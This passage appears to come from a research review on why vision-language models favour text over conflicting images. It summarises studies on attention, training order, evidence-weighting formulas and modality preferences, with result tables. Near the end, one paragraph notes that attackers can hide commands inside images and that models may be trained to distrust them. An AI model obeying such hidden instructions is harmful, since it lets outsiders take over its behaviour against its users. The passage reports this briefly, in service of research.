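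Raising a model's attention to images does not reliably stop it from following text, as it should if too little attention were the cause. When Pan and colleagues raised attention to the image in 30 randomly chosen heads, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers hardly changed. Raising it in every head worked about as well as raising it in 30 selected heads, so the extra attention seems to help only when it reaches the heads that settle conflicts between text and image. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a model attended more to the image, but its accuracy with distracting text barely improved.

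The usual measurements can also exaggerate how little attention a model gives to images. *Diagnosing the Curse*, by He, Liao and colleagues, points out that a larger image produces many more visual tokens, which lowers the average attention per token. Suppose an image gets 40% of all attention. With 400 visual tokens, each gets 0.1% on average. Doubling the image's width and height gives 1,600 tokens with an average of 0.025% each, so the model appears to neglect the image four times as much, although the image still gets 40% of all attention.

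### When words contradict a face or a voice

The clearest evidence that text can displace usable perceptual evidence comes from a study of video clips of people speaking. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to judge a speaker's sentiment from the transcript, voice and face. Each input reaches the model as a block of vectors. They could replace any block with a placeholder, so they could test the same trained model with and without the transcript.

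Wang and colleagues defined a conflict as a clip whose transcript suggests the wrong sentiment while the voice or face clearly suggests the right one. People had judged each input separately for two Chinese datasets, but for two English datasets the researchers relied on models that each received a single input.

| Dataset | Test conflicts | Correct when inputs agree | Correct in conflicts | Correct in the same conflicts without text |
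|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI (English) | 36 | 95% | 22% | 63% |
| CMU-MOSEI (English) | 20 | 98% | 17% | 87% |
| CH-SIMS (Chinese) | 31 | 90% | 39% | 69% |
| CH-SIMSv2 (Chinese) | 73 | 94% | 59% | 83% |

The model was right on 90–98% of clips when the inputs agreed and on 17–59% when they conflicted. Removing the text raised its accuracy on the same conflicting clips to 63–87%, so the model could often interpret the voice and face correctly, but the text overrode them. However, the conflict sets are small and contain only cases where the text is wrong.

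Differences between the datasets also suggest that the training data is a cause. In the English training sets, the text was right and the voice or face wrong five to ten times as often as the reverse, so following the text was a good strategy. The voice and face were also weak predictors in those sets. In the Chinese training sets, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, and a model with the same architecture followed misleading text less often. But it still followed the text in 61% of the CH-SIMS conflicts, so the training data may not be the only cause.

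Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal state when it had all three inputs with its state when it had only one, to find where in the network text becomes dominant. After subtracting the state produced by placeholders alone, they measured how closely the directions matched, with 1 meaning the same direction. The match with the text-only state averaged 0.49 to 0.63 over the first two thirds of the layers and 0.68 to 0.81 over the last third, while the match with the face-only state fell. They call this growing alignment with one input near the output "dominant-modality collapse".

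The collapse also occurs without text. On CMU-MOSI, the state then matched the voice-only state (0.93, against 0.38 for the face), much as the theory of modality competition would predict. Wang and colleagues caution that alignment does not measure how much an input contributes to the answer. The state generally matched text just as closely when the inputs agreed, so conflict between them does not explain the match.

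They then changed the training but kept the architecture. The model had to predict the sentiment from each input separately, and it received no training signal for its combined answer when the voice or face clearly disagreed with the text. On CMU-MOSI, this lowered the late match with text from 0.81 to 0.74 and the share of conflicts in which the model followed the text from 78% to 72%.

Larger VLMs follow the transcript too. Wang and colleagues built MR-Bench-H, a set of 900 clips that three people checked. In 620 of them, the words suggest the wrong sentiment, as when a speaker says sarcastically, "there's no place I would rather be than here". In the other 280, the words are right and the face or gestures mislead. Given only the muted video, three VLMs were right on 61–69% of clips in the first group, but adding the transcript lowered their accuracy to 13–22%. On the second group, the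 transcript raised it from 41–61% to 98–99%. A clip entered the first group only if at least three of four text-only language models misread its transcript, so these figures do not show how often words mislead in ordinary speech.

Systems without a language-model backbone also make this kind of error. On the 620 clips with misleading words, the Qwen3-0.6B system scored 59%, and nine older methods that combine the inputs without such a backbone scored 53 to 61%. These scores are evidence against the narrow claim that the language backbone causes the bias, but weaker evidence against the head-start argument, because the older methods received their text as features from BERT, a pretrained language model.

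### Models that learn from images and text together

If adding vision late causes the preference, models that learn from images and text together from the start should have less of it. Studies comparing the two approaches disagree even on which produces better vision. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that combining the inputs early prevents "vision laziness" and strengthens visual learning. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) finds that, at any given model size, adding vision later produces better vision performance, while combining the inputs early better preserves text performance. The visual advantage of adding vision later shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.5), where N is the number of parameters, so it halves each time the model quadruples in size.

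*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) also finds an advantage for early fusion, which shrinks as models grow and increases with the share of text in the training data. In that paper, early fusion means that the network has no separate vision encoder, so the result is more relevant to design than to the order of training. All three findings concern how well models learn, not which source they rely on when text and images conflict.

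*CAER* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions that contained a false premise about an image. InternVL3-8B accepted the premise in 74% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 33%. Both models attach a vision encoder to a language backbone, and both answered about 70% of ordinary questions about the same images correctly. Models of the same general design can therefore differ greatly in how often they accept false text.

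Their results also include two models from the same developer that were trained in different orders: Qwen3-VL, which gained vision late, and Qwen3.5, which had it from the start. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the false premise in 33.5% of cases, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-8B's 32.6%. The two models also differ in size and training data, which could have hidden an effect of training order. But if adding vision late were the main cause of the preference for text, Qwen3.5-9B should have done noticeably better.

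## The evidence-strength explanation: text usually says more

According to the evidence-strength explanation, models follow text mainly because reading an answer is easier than working it out from pixels. If a passage describes the sky as grey and a photograph shows it blue, even a system with no preference for either source will follow the passage whenever the passage is the stronger evidence.

### How people combine sight and touch

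Experiments on people show how the ideal observer model works. In one by Ernst and Banks (2002), people judged the height of a ridge of about 55 millimetres that they could see, feel, or both. The apparatus could make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres, and could add noise to the visual display. The estimate with the least scatter is a weighted average:

S = w_V·S_V + w_H·S_H, where w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²) and w_H = 1 − w_V

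S_V and S_H are the height estimates from vision and touch, and σ_V² and σ_H² are their variances. The less a sense's estimates vary, the more weight it gets.

Ernst and Banks first tested each sense alone. By touch, people could tell two ridges apart when their heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% with a clear display and 20% with the noisiest one. These thresholds are proportional to σ, so vision should have a weight of 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²) = 0.82 with the clear display and 0.15 with the noisiest one. When people used both senses, their judgements came close to these predictions. They relied mostly on vision when the display was clear and shifted to relying mostly on touch as the noise increased. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was visible.

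### A formula for conflicts between text and image

Barua and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a choice between two answers. Let q be the question, t the passage, v the image, a_T the answer that the passage supports and a_V the answer that the image supports. They measure a model's preference as log-odds:

s_J = log [P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q)]

The value is zero when the model assigns both answers the same probability, positive when it assigns the text's answer a higher one, and negative when it assigns the image's answer a higher one. The probability of the text's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−s_J)), which is 73% for a value of 1 and 88% for a value of 2.

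Bayes' rule splits this preference into the evidence and the prior. Leaving out q, which appears in every term:

s_J = log [P(t, v | a_T) / P(t, v | a_V)] + log [P(a_T) / P(a_V)]

The last term, π_0, is the model's preference between the two answers when it has only the question. It expresses the language prior as a number.

The next step needs an assumption, that the text and the image are independent given the answer: P(t, v | a) = P(t | a)·P(v | a). In other words, for someone who already knows the answer, reading the passage would give no further clue to what the image looks like. The assumption would fail for a caption whose writer had misread the same blurred photograph, because the two sources would then share an error. If it holds, the evidence splits into two parts that add up:

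s_J = e_T + e_V + π_0

Here e_T = log [P(t | a_T) / P(t | a_V)] is the strength of the text evidence and e_V = log [P(v | a_T) / P(v | a_V)] is the strength of the visual evidence. When the text and image conflict, e_T is normally positive and e_V negative. A less reliable cue has a value closer to zero, so the formula needs no separate weight for reliability.

e_T can't be observed directly, but a model given the question and the passage without the image has a preference of s_T = e_T + π_0. Subtracting π_0, its preference given only the question, leaves e_T. Replacing the passage with the image gives e_V in the same way. These three measurements predict the model's preference when it has the question, the passage and the image.

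This version describes a system in which each source counts as much in combination as it does alone. Real models may depart from that, so Barua and colleagues add two weights:

s_J = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

Each combination of model and dataset has a single fitted β_T and β_V, shared by every question in the dataset. The ratio β_T/β_V is the integration bias. When it is above 1, a unit of text evidence counts for more than a unit of visual evidence.

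A model can follow text even when it gives text less weight than the image. Suppose e_T = 4.06, e_V = −2, β_T = 0.563, β_V = 1 and π_0 = 0. The magnitudes are illustrative, but the two ratios, 2.03 for the evidence and 0.563 for the weights, come from Qwen3.5-4B on everyday photographs. The preference is 0.563 × 4.06 − 2 = 0.29, which gives the text's answer a probability of 57%. The table shows what happens when one quantity changes.

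| Case | e_T | e_V | β_T | β_V | s_J | Probability of the text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.06 | −2 | 0.563 | 1 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Visual evidence half as strong | 4.06 | −1 | 0.563 | 1 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Equal weights | 4.06 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2.06 | 89% |
| Text only as strong as the image | 2 | −2 | 0.563 | 1 | −0.87 | 29% |

Halving the visual evidence raises text-following from 57% to 78%, although the weights stay the same. With no prior preference, the model is more likely to follow the text when the text evidence is more than β_V/β_T (here 1.78) times as strong as the visual evidence. The measured averages for Qwen3.5-4B (e_T = 6.13, e_V = −3.01, β_T = 0.426, β_V = 0.756, π_0 = −0.15) give 55% text-following, close to the 57% above.

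### Testing the formula

Barua and colleagues collected 2,765 conflicts between images and text passages. A thousand involved scanned documents and another thousand involved everyday photographs, with false passages from Deng and colleagues' benchmark. The other 765 involved real-world scenes, for which Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages. The researchers blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to 32 pixels, and replaced the passage's words with random ones at six levels, from none to all of them. Combining these levels gave 36 versions of each conflict, which they ran on four small open VLMs.

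The models' preferences shifted gradually towards whichever source was in better condition, faster on some tasks than others. With clear scanned documents, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image, but a two-pixel blur was enough to move it to the text, probably because small print quickly becomes unreadable. On the other two datasets the change was more gradual.

In a harder test, Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict preferences on new questions in the 25 versions in which both were degraded. They did the same for several rival rules. The table gives R², the share of the variation in a model's preferences that each rule accounts for, averaged over the three datasets.

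| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the source with the stronger preference | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights fixed at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction between text and image | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
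| Two weights, a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The first rule failed because it ignores the weaker source, which evidently still influenced the models. Fixing both weights at 1 also reduced accuracy, so the models depart from simple addition. The interaction term, which lets the strength of the image change how much the passage counts, raised R² by no more than 0.001. This supports the independence assumption as a description of the models' behaviour, even though attention can mix the two inputs in any layer. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which is a much more flexible method, used the same three measurements and improved on the formula by at most 0.015.

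The formula fits some models less well. For Qwen3.5-4B, the best-fitting weight on the prior was 0.53 to 0.66 instead of the 1 that Bayes' rule requires, so the question's wording influenced this model less than the formula implies. The poorer fit for Gemma 3 may partly reflect how Barua and colleagues scored its answers. Gemma 3's probabilities depended heavily on details such as capital letters, and the scores made sense only after the researchers began the model's replies with "The answer is".

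If the weights reflect how a model combines its sources, they should not depend on how an experimenter weakens the evidence. Barua and colleagues checked this by blacking out pixels instead of blurring them, and by making passages vaguer instead of garbling them. One passage first described a ski with the name Rossignol "clearly visible on the side", then became vaguer in steps until it mentioned no brand. The original weights predicted the new preferences about as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² never differing by more than 0.021.

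These results are based on the probabilities the models assign to given answers, but users see generated text. When the models reasoned about each conflict and then chose between the two answers, their choices matched the preference measured from those probabilities in 75 to 82% of cases. The match rose to 82 to 94% in the third of cases with the strongest preferences.

### How unequal the evidence was

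With clean inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average visual evidence for each of the four models on every dataset. The models also favoured the passage's answer in 92 to 96% of cases when given only the passage, but favoured the image's answer in 69 to 91% when given only the image. The table shows the evidence ratios and integration biases for these models and for three larger ones on which Barua and colleagues repeated the analysis.

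| Model | Evidence ratio: documents | Evidence ratio: photographs | Evidence ratio: real-world scenes | Integration bias: documents | Integration bias: photographs | Integration bias: real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.36 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.20 | 1.31 | 2.42 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
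| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.46 | 2.01 | 3.39 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.58 | 1.41 | 3.77 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.29 | 1.85 | 3.03 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.86 | 2.83 | 3.07 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

These figures explain why Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image on documents but the text on real-world scenes. Its integration bias was nearly the same on both (0.66 and 0.68), and at those values text wins only if it is about one and a half times as strong as the image. The text was slightly below that threshold on documents and almost three times as strong as the image on real-world scenes. A model's preference can therefore seem erratic when researchers count wins, but be predictable when they measure the strength of the evidence.

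The results also limit how much a bias in weighting can explain. Gemma 3 4B followed the text more often than Qwen3.5-4B did, yet it weighted the two sources almost equally on documents and photographs. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text clearly more weight on more than one dataset, and its bias on real-world scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09 when Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to averages instead of individual questions. The lower values for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V hardly changed.

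Size alone accounts for part of the drop in bias from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3.5, because the bias had already fallen to about 1.0 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The rest could come from better training, in particular Qwen3.5's joint training on images and text, but the two generations differ in vision encoder, attention design and training data as well as in the order of training. Nobody has changed one of these while holding the others fixed and then measured the weights.

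### Where the weighing goes wrong

So far the evidence favours the view that models appear biased toward text largely because text usually gives them stronger evidence. But two other studies compared models with an ideal observer, and both found errors that differences in evidence strength do not explain.

In their experiment with the marker on a ruled line, Xie and Alanwar gave the picture and the sentence six levels of precision each. The least precise sentence gave a range covering half the line. On conflict trials, the two cues differed by 5 or 10% of the line's length. For each of the 36 combinations, they estimated the weight a model gave the picture and compared it with the weight an ideal observer would have given, based on how accurately that model read the picture alone.

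A slope summarises how a model's weight on the picture changes with the ideal weight. At a slope of 1, the two rise at the same rate. At 0.11, the lowest value, an increase of 0.50 in the ideal weight raises the model's weight by less than 0.06.

| Model | Slope, all positions in the range equally likely | Slope, midpoint most likely | First slope, without the instruction to combine the sources |
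|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The first two columns differ because the ideal depends on how the sentence is read. If the sentence says that the marker is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the picture suggests 0.45, an observer who treats every position in the range as equally likely has no reason to move towards 0.5, but one who takes the midpoint as the best guess does. The first reading is closer to what the sentence says, but two of the six models are almost perfectly calibrated under the second. The other four fall well short of the ideal on either reading.

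On average the models relied too little on the picture. Their mean weights on it ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Because the models often copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence, a weight of 0.3 on the picture often means that a model copied the text on most trials and read the picture on the rest. This is compatible with Barua and colleagues' rejection of winner-takes-all behaviour, because they measured probabilities, whereas Xie and Alanwar recorded only each model's top-ranked answer. A model can blend two sources in its probabilities and still output the text's number whenever that number is slightly more probable than any other.

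Two further results from the ruler experiment complicate matters. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler's marks, making positions hard to judge, five models gave the picture almost no weight, even though it was still useful evidence. Their mean weights were 0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. And for three of the five models tested both ways, the slope rose noticeably when the prompt no longer included an instruction to combine the two sources. Barua and colleagues found stable weights with the prompt held constant, so those weights describe a model with a particular prompt, and possibly not the model in general.

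The other study, by Basavaraj and Chandel, concerns retrieved documents. They asked models 2,000 questions about photographs and supplied captions that replaced the right answer with a similar wrong one, such as another animal. Their formula is the one above with different letters, and they estimated it from forced choices between the two answers, asked in both orders. They measured everything twice so they could correct for random error, which would otherwise make both weights look too small.

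| Model | Weight on image | Weight on text | Text-to-image ratio | Followed text in both items of a pair | Followed image in both | Gave the same answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

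The ratios range from 0.68 to 1.32, so two models overweighted text and one clearly overweighted the image relative to its own evidence. The models rank in the same order in the last three columns, which show the results for pairs of an item and its reverse. This makes it less likely that the ratios are an artefact of the formula.

Qwen2-VL followed the image far more often than the text, although it weighted the two almost equally. The photographs probably gave it stronger evidence than the captions did, which is plausible for questions such as which animal is in the picture. Text is therefore often, but not always, the stronger source. Across the datasets of Barua and colleagues, its advantage was smallest on documents, where a legible image contains the answer in print.

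Both weights were below 1 for every model, meaning that each source moved the answer less when the other was present. Weights somewhat below 1 may be better than weights of exactly 1, because the formula assumes that both sources describe the same thing, and a flat contradiction is a reason to doubt that. A careful reader who sees a cat in a sharp photograph and reads "dog" in the caption would probably conclude that the caption belongs to another picture. Ernst and Banks noted that people may discount a source when the discrepancy is large, and they kept their own discrepancies to 11% or less.

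Always trusting the image would sometimes reduce accuracy. Basavaraj and Chandel replaced a model's answer with its image-only answer whenever the two differed. This raised accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points when the documents were false, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points when the documents were correct and the photographs were heavily blurred.

### Larger and closed models

Most of these measurements come from small open models. The largest model in the three studies with natural-language passages or sentences has 32 billion parameters. Two of the four models Basavaraj and Chandel measured are from the older LLaVA family, and they ran three of the four in a compressed 4-bit form. The log-odds method needs a model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold, so for one closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Basavaraj and Chandel could only count answers. On 500 questions, its accuracy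 was 96.8% with a correct document and 60.2% with a false one, and it repeated the false claim in 33.8% of cases. The figures were similar for InternVL3, the open model that favoured images most. The Gemini results show that a recent commercial model also gives up correct answers when a document contradicts them, but they do not show whether it weighs the evidence badly.

For numerical estimates, an experimenter can calculate weights from the answers alone. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) did this with nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models judged the position of a marker, the ratio of two line lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. They received each item as an image, as text, or as both. The text was a drawing made of keyboard characters in the first two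 tasks and a description of the path in the third.

Most models were more accurate from text than from images, except on the path task, where the description was long and complicated. When Ma and colleagues blurred the images of lines, many of the models correctly gave the images less weight. The failures did not all favour text. GPT-5 Mini worked out the path distances almost perfectly from the description, so it should have nearly ignored its much less accurate answer from the image, but it gave that answer enough weight to make its combined answers worse. Its accuracy on the text may be due to reasoning, which Ma and colleagues had set to the lowest level but could not switch off.

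When Llama 4 Maverick had both the description and the picture, its errors were smaller than those of the best reliability-weighted average of its answers from each alone, the formula that Ernst and Banks used for people. This is possible because that average is optimal only among simple weighted averages, under particular assumptions about the noise. A model with both inputs can also use one to interpret the other, for instance by checking a distance in the description against the picture. Additive formulas may therefore fit capable models less well than the small models researchers have mostly tested them on.

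### Why the text evidence is so strong

The formula takes the strength of each source from the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't explain why text moves a model so much. For Qwen3.5-4B on photographs, the average text strength is e_T = 6.13. A passage of that strength multiplies the odds of its answer by e^6.13, or about 460, which would be right for a source that picks the correct one of two answers 99.8% of the time. The corresponding figure for the image is 95%. The scores only approximate true odds, because Barua and colleagues average them over the tokens of an answer. Still, few documents deserve that much trust, and a comparison with the ideal observer cannot detect this kind of excessive reliance on text.

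The training-data and architecture explanations could both account for this. A model trained on captions and documents that nearly always matched their images would treat any passage as close to certain, which would appear in the formula as a large e_T. A connector or backbone that passes on little of the encoder's information would appear as a small e_V. The evidence-strength explanation differs from the other two only about the last step, where the model combines the evidence from each source. For that step, the results of Barua and colleagues are evidence against a general tendency to overweight text, since four of their seven models gave text less weight than images on every dataset.

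The weights are also unexplained. Barua and colleagues fit them to behaviour and say that their framework does not predict how they differ between models. The framework also does not explain why Qwen2.5-VL-3B needed different weights for different material, with a bias of 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs. Barua and colleagues varied the passage and the image but not the prior, so the formula remains untested on images that contradict what a model already associates with a word, such as a banana recoloured purple.

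## The case against a general preference for text

The first three positions are attempts to explain why models follow text. The fourth is that models have no general preference for text. If that is right, a finding of "text bias" may mostly reflect the test's design.

### The same passage as text and as an image

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim gave 13 models the same evidence either as a text passage or as an image of that passage, in black letters on white. The three models they checked could transcribe such images almost perfectly, so poor reading is unlikely to explain the results.

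Each passage contradicted the answer a model gave from memory. To find that answer, the researchers asked each question five times without a passage and kept only the questions the model answered the same way every time. If the model's answer was wrong, the passage gave the right one. The passages came from ConflictQA, where a language model wrote whole passages supporting a different answer, and NQ-Swap, which takes real passages and replaces only the answer with another name.

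A model counted as following a passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts. The gap between the two forms is the difference between the rates (image minus text), divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. A model that follows the image in 60% of cases and the text in 40% has a gap of 20, and a negative gap means that the model followed the text more often. In a second test, the model received two passages with different false answers, one as text and one as an image, in both orders. The table shows the gaps for nine of the models.

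| Model | ConflictQA: one passage | ConflictQA: both, image first | ConflictQA: both, text first | NQ-Swap: one passage | NQ-Swap: both, image first | NQ-Swap: both, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 79 | 85 | 23 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 2 | 63 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 2 | −38 | 79 | 13 | −56 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2 | −19 | 66 | 5 | −12 | 17 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0 | −21 | 85 | 9 | −40 | 43 |
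| InternVL3-8B | −1 | −93 | 59 | 3 | −47 | 22 |
| OmniVinci | −2 | −65 | 87 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −5 | −82 | −86 | −10 | −31 | −43 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −9 | −95 | −95 | −34 | −79 | −76 |

When given a single passage, most models followed it slightly more often as an image than as text. This gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which on ConflictQA adopted the passage's answer in about 53% of cases when the passage was an image and 21% when it was text.

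With two passages, eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap switched between favoring the text and favoring the image when the order changed, and nearly all of these favored the second passage. When InternVL3-8B gave one of the two false answers on ConflictQA, it chose the text's answer 97% of the time if the text came last, and the image's 79% of the time if the image came last. In control runs where both passages had the same form, the gaps never exceeded about 20, so position alone probably doesn't explain such large swings.

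The dataset mattered too. OmniVinci's strong reversal on ConflictQA disappeared on NQ-Swap. Lee, Yoon and Kim suggest that form matters more when the two passages differ more. ConflictQA's passages share little wording, whereas 98% of the NQ-Swap pairs they compared were identical once the answers were removed.

These results are strong evidence against a text preference shared by all models, but weaker evidence against stable preferences in individual models. Both LLaVA models favoured text in every condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always favoured the image. The gaps can also make small differences look large. GPT-5.4 rarely adopted either false answer on NQ-Swap, so its gap of 7 corresponds to a difference of only 1.6 percentage points.

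Even the way a model's software prepares an image can change the result. LLaVA-1.6 divides images into square views 336 pixels wide. When Lee, Yoon and Kim prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images this way, its one-passage gap on NQ-Swap moved from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. The reverse change barely affected LLaVA, whose gap moved to −31.

A larger limitation is that both sources in these tests consist of words. The experiment shows that models have no general preference for the text channel, but it does not test whether they favour words over what a photograph shows.

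### Attempts to remove the gap

Lee, Yoon and Kim then tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B treat the two forms more equally by training it on 2,620 examples of conflicting evidence. On ConflictQA, this lowered the model's gap from 74 to 52 when the image came last, but barely changed it when the text came last (−69 to −67). The trained model followed a single misleading image in 83% of cases, down from 93%, and a reliable one in 84%, up from 80%.

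The choice of training examples may explain why the improvement was so one-sided. In 70% of them, the false passage was an image and the model had to give the true answer. None of these examples trained it to reject false text. When Deng and colleagues trained a model on false text, it largely stopped following such text, so the small effect here doesn't show that the imbalance is hard to train away.

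An instruction to consider both sources reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's imbalance more than the training did, moving its gaps from −69 to −18 and from 74 to 46. But the same instruction made GPT-5.4 less balanced, raising its gap from 2 to 71 with the image first and from 63 to 80 with the text first.

### Harder text, more reliance on images

In most tests of text bias, the text states an answer outright. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) uses text from which a model often has to work out the answer. One task asks whether two points in a network are connected. The model receives a drawing of the network and a table of its connections, but the researchers altered the table so that it implies the opposite answer. The other tasks involve the curvature of functions, the roots of polynomials, science questions, and descriptions of where objects are in a photograph.

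As the text became more complex, the models relied on it less. They tended to follow the table for networks with few connections, but for networks with 32 or more, most followed only the drawing. With polynomials, they mostly used the formula when it was linear and shifted towards the graph at degree two and above. The pattern was less clear in science, where harder questions mainly led to more wrong answers.

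Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured preference as the percentage of answers that matched the image minus the percentage that matched the text, so positive values favour the image. They counted only questions that a model got right when the sources agreed. In the published version, the preference ranged from 57 points towards the image to 85 points towards the text across five models and five tasks. The table gives figures from the first version for two of the models, along with their accuracy from each source alone.

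| Task | GPT-4o: text alone | GPT-4o: image alone | GPT-4o: preference | Llama 3.2 90B: text alone | Llama 3.2 90B: image alone | Llama 3.2 90B: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected points | 84% | 96% | +52 | 59% | 55% | −8 |
| Curvature | 90% | 93% | −65 | 86% | 54% | −54 |
| Polynomial roots | 34% | 99% | +42 | 29% | 17% | −29 |
| Science | 90% | 85% | +19 | 85% | 51% | −46 |
| Positions of objects | 96% | 68% | +7 | 98% | 13% | −72 |

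Four models have both accuracy figures, which gives 20 combinations of model and task. In 15 of them, when the two sources conflicted, the model more often followed the one that gave it higher accuracy alone. This is roughly what the evidence-strength explanation predicts, although accuracy is only a crude measure of how much a source influences a model. GPT-4o accounts for three of the five exceptions. On curvature, it was about equally accurate from the formula and the graph, yet it strongly favoured the formula.

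### Models that favour images

Some VLMs follow an image instead of conflicting text even when the text is easy to read, much as some robot policies follow the scene instead of the instruction. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as an image of a dog with "A photo of a cat". They asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report either what the image showed or what the caption said.

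InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had much more trouble reporting the caption than the image. Qwen2.5-VL handled both requests well on most of the five datasets, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it often gave the caption's answer when asked about the image. Because the question named the source to use, these errors show that the models failed to select the right source. They don't show which source a model would give more weight as evidence.

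Hua and colleagues recovered both the image's label and the caption's label from the models' internal states, so the models had kept both. They sorted the final-layer states into clusters and checked which label the clusters matched better. The more the clusters favored the requested source's label over the other, the more accurate the model was (a correlation of 0.94).

Model size may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in only 13.4% of cases where image and text conflicted, but that preference for the image grew with size in all five model families tested. The larger models favoured images in the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families but still favoured text in the others.

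The preference for images is stronger in omni-modal models, which accept sound as well as images and text. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten of them 1,000 examples, each combining an image, a recording and a sentence about three different things. The models had to choose which of three labels, one for each item, best described what the example was "mainly about". Eight chose the image's label more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence's label in 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the sentence's label in 52% of cases. No model chose the recording's label more than 21% of the time.

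The text in this test was a single sentence such as "the bird is squawking", which is weaker evidence than a detailed passage. The question may also favour images, since a question asked about a photograph and a short sentence is naturally taken to be about the photograph. Yan and colleagues show that text dominance is not universal, but not that omni-modal models would ignore a false document.

*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the input channel from the kind of evidence it carries. The image was either a photograph or a written statement on a white background, and the audio was either a natural sound or a spoken statement. The paper tested five omni-modal models on all four combinations, and the image was the most common source of the answer in 18 of the 20 cases.

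Models were less likely to follow an image when it showed words instead of a photograph, but more likely to follow audio when it was speech instead of a natural sound. When the audio was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the image in 49.7% of cases if it was a photograph and 12.7% if it was a written statement. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 E4B followed the audio in 0.9% of cases if it was a natural sound and 25.4% if it was speech. Piao and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training may be responsible, because vision encoders mostly learn what pictures show, while many audio encoders start from speech recognition. Their results are direct evidence that models do not favour symbolic cues in every channel.

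The evidence is mixed overall, but models consistently favored text in one test of conflicting instructions. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes giving six models two harmless but incompatible instructions, one as text and one in an image. The models followed either kind almost perfectly when it came alone, but when the two conflicted, they followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often, even though the experiment varied the order. However, obeying an instruction is different from accepting a claim about the world. Developers may also train models to distrust instructions inside images, since attackers can hide commands there.

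### Can measured evidence predict the winner?

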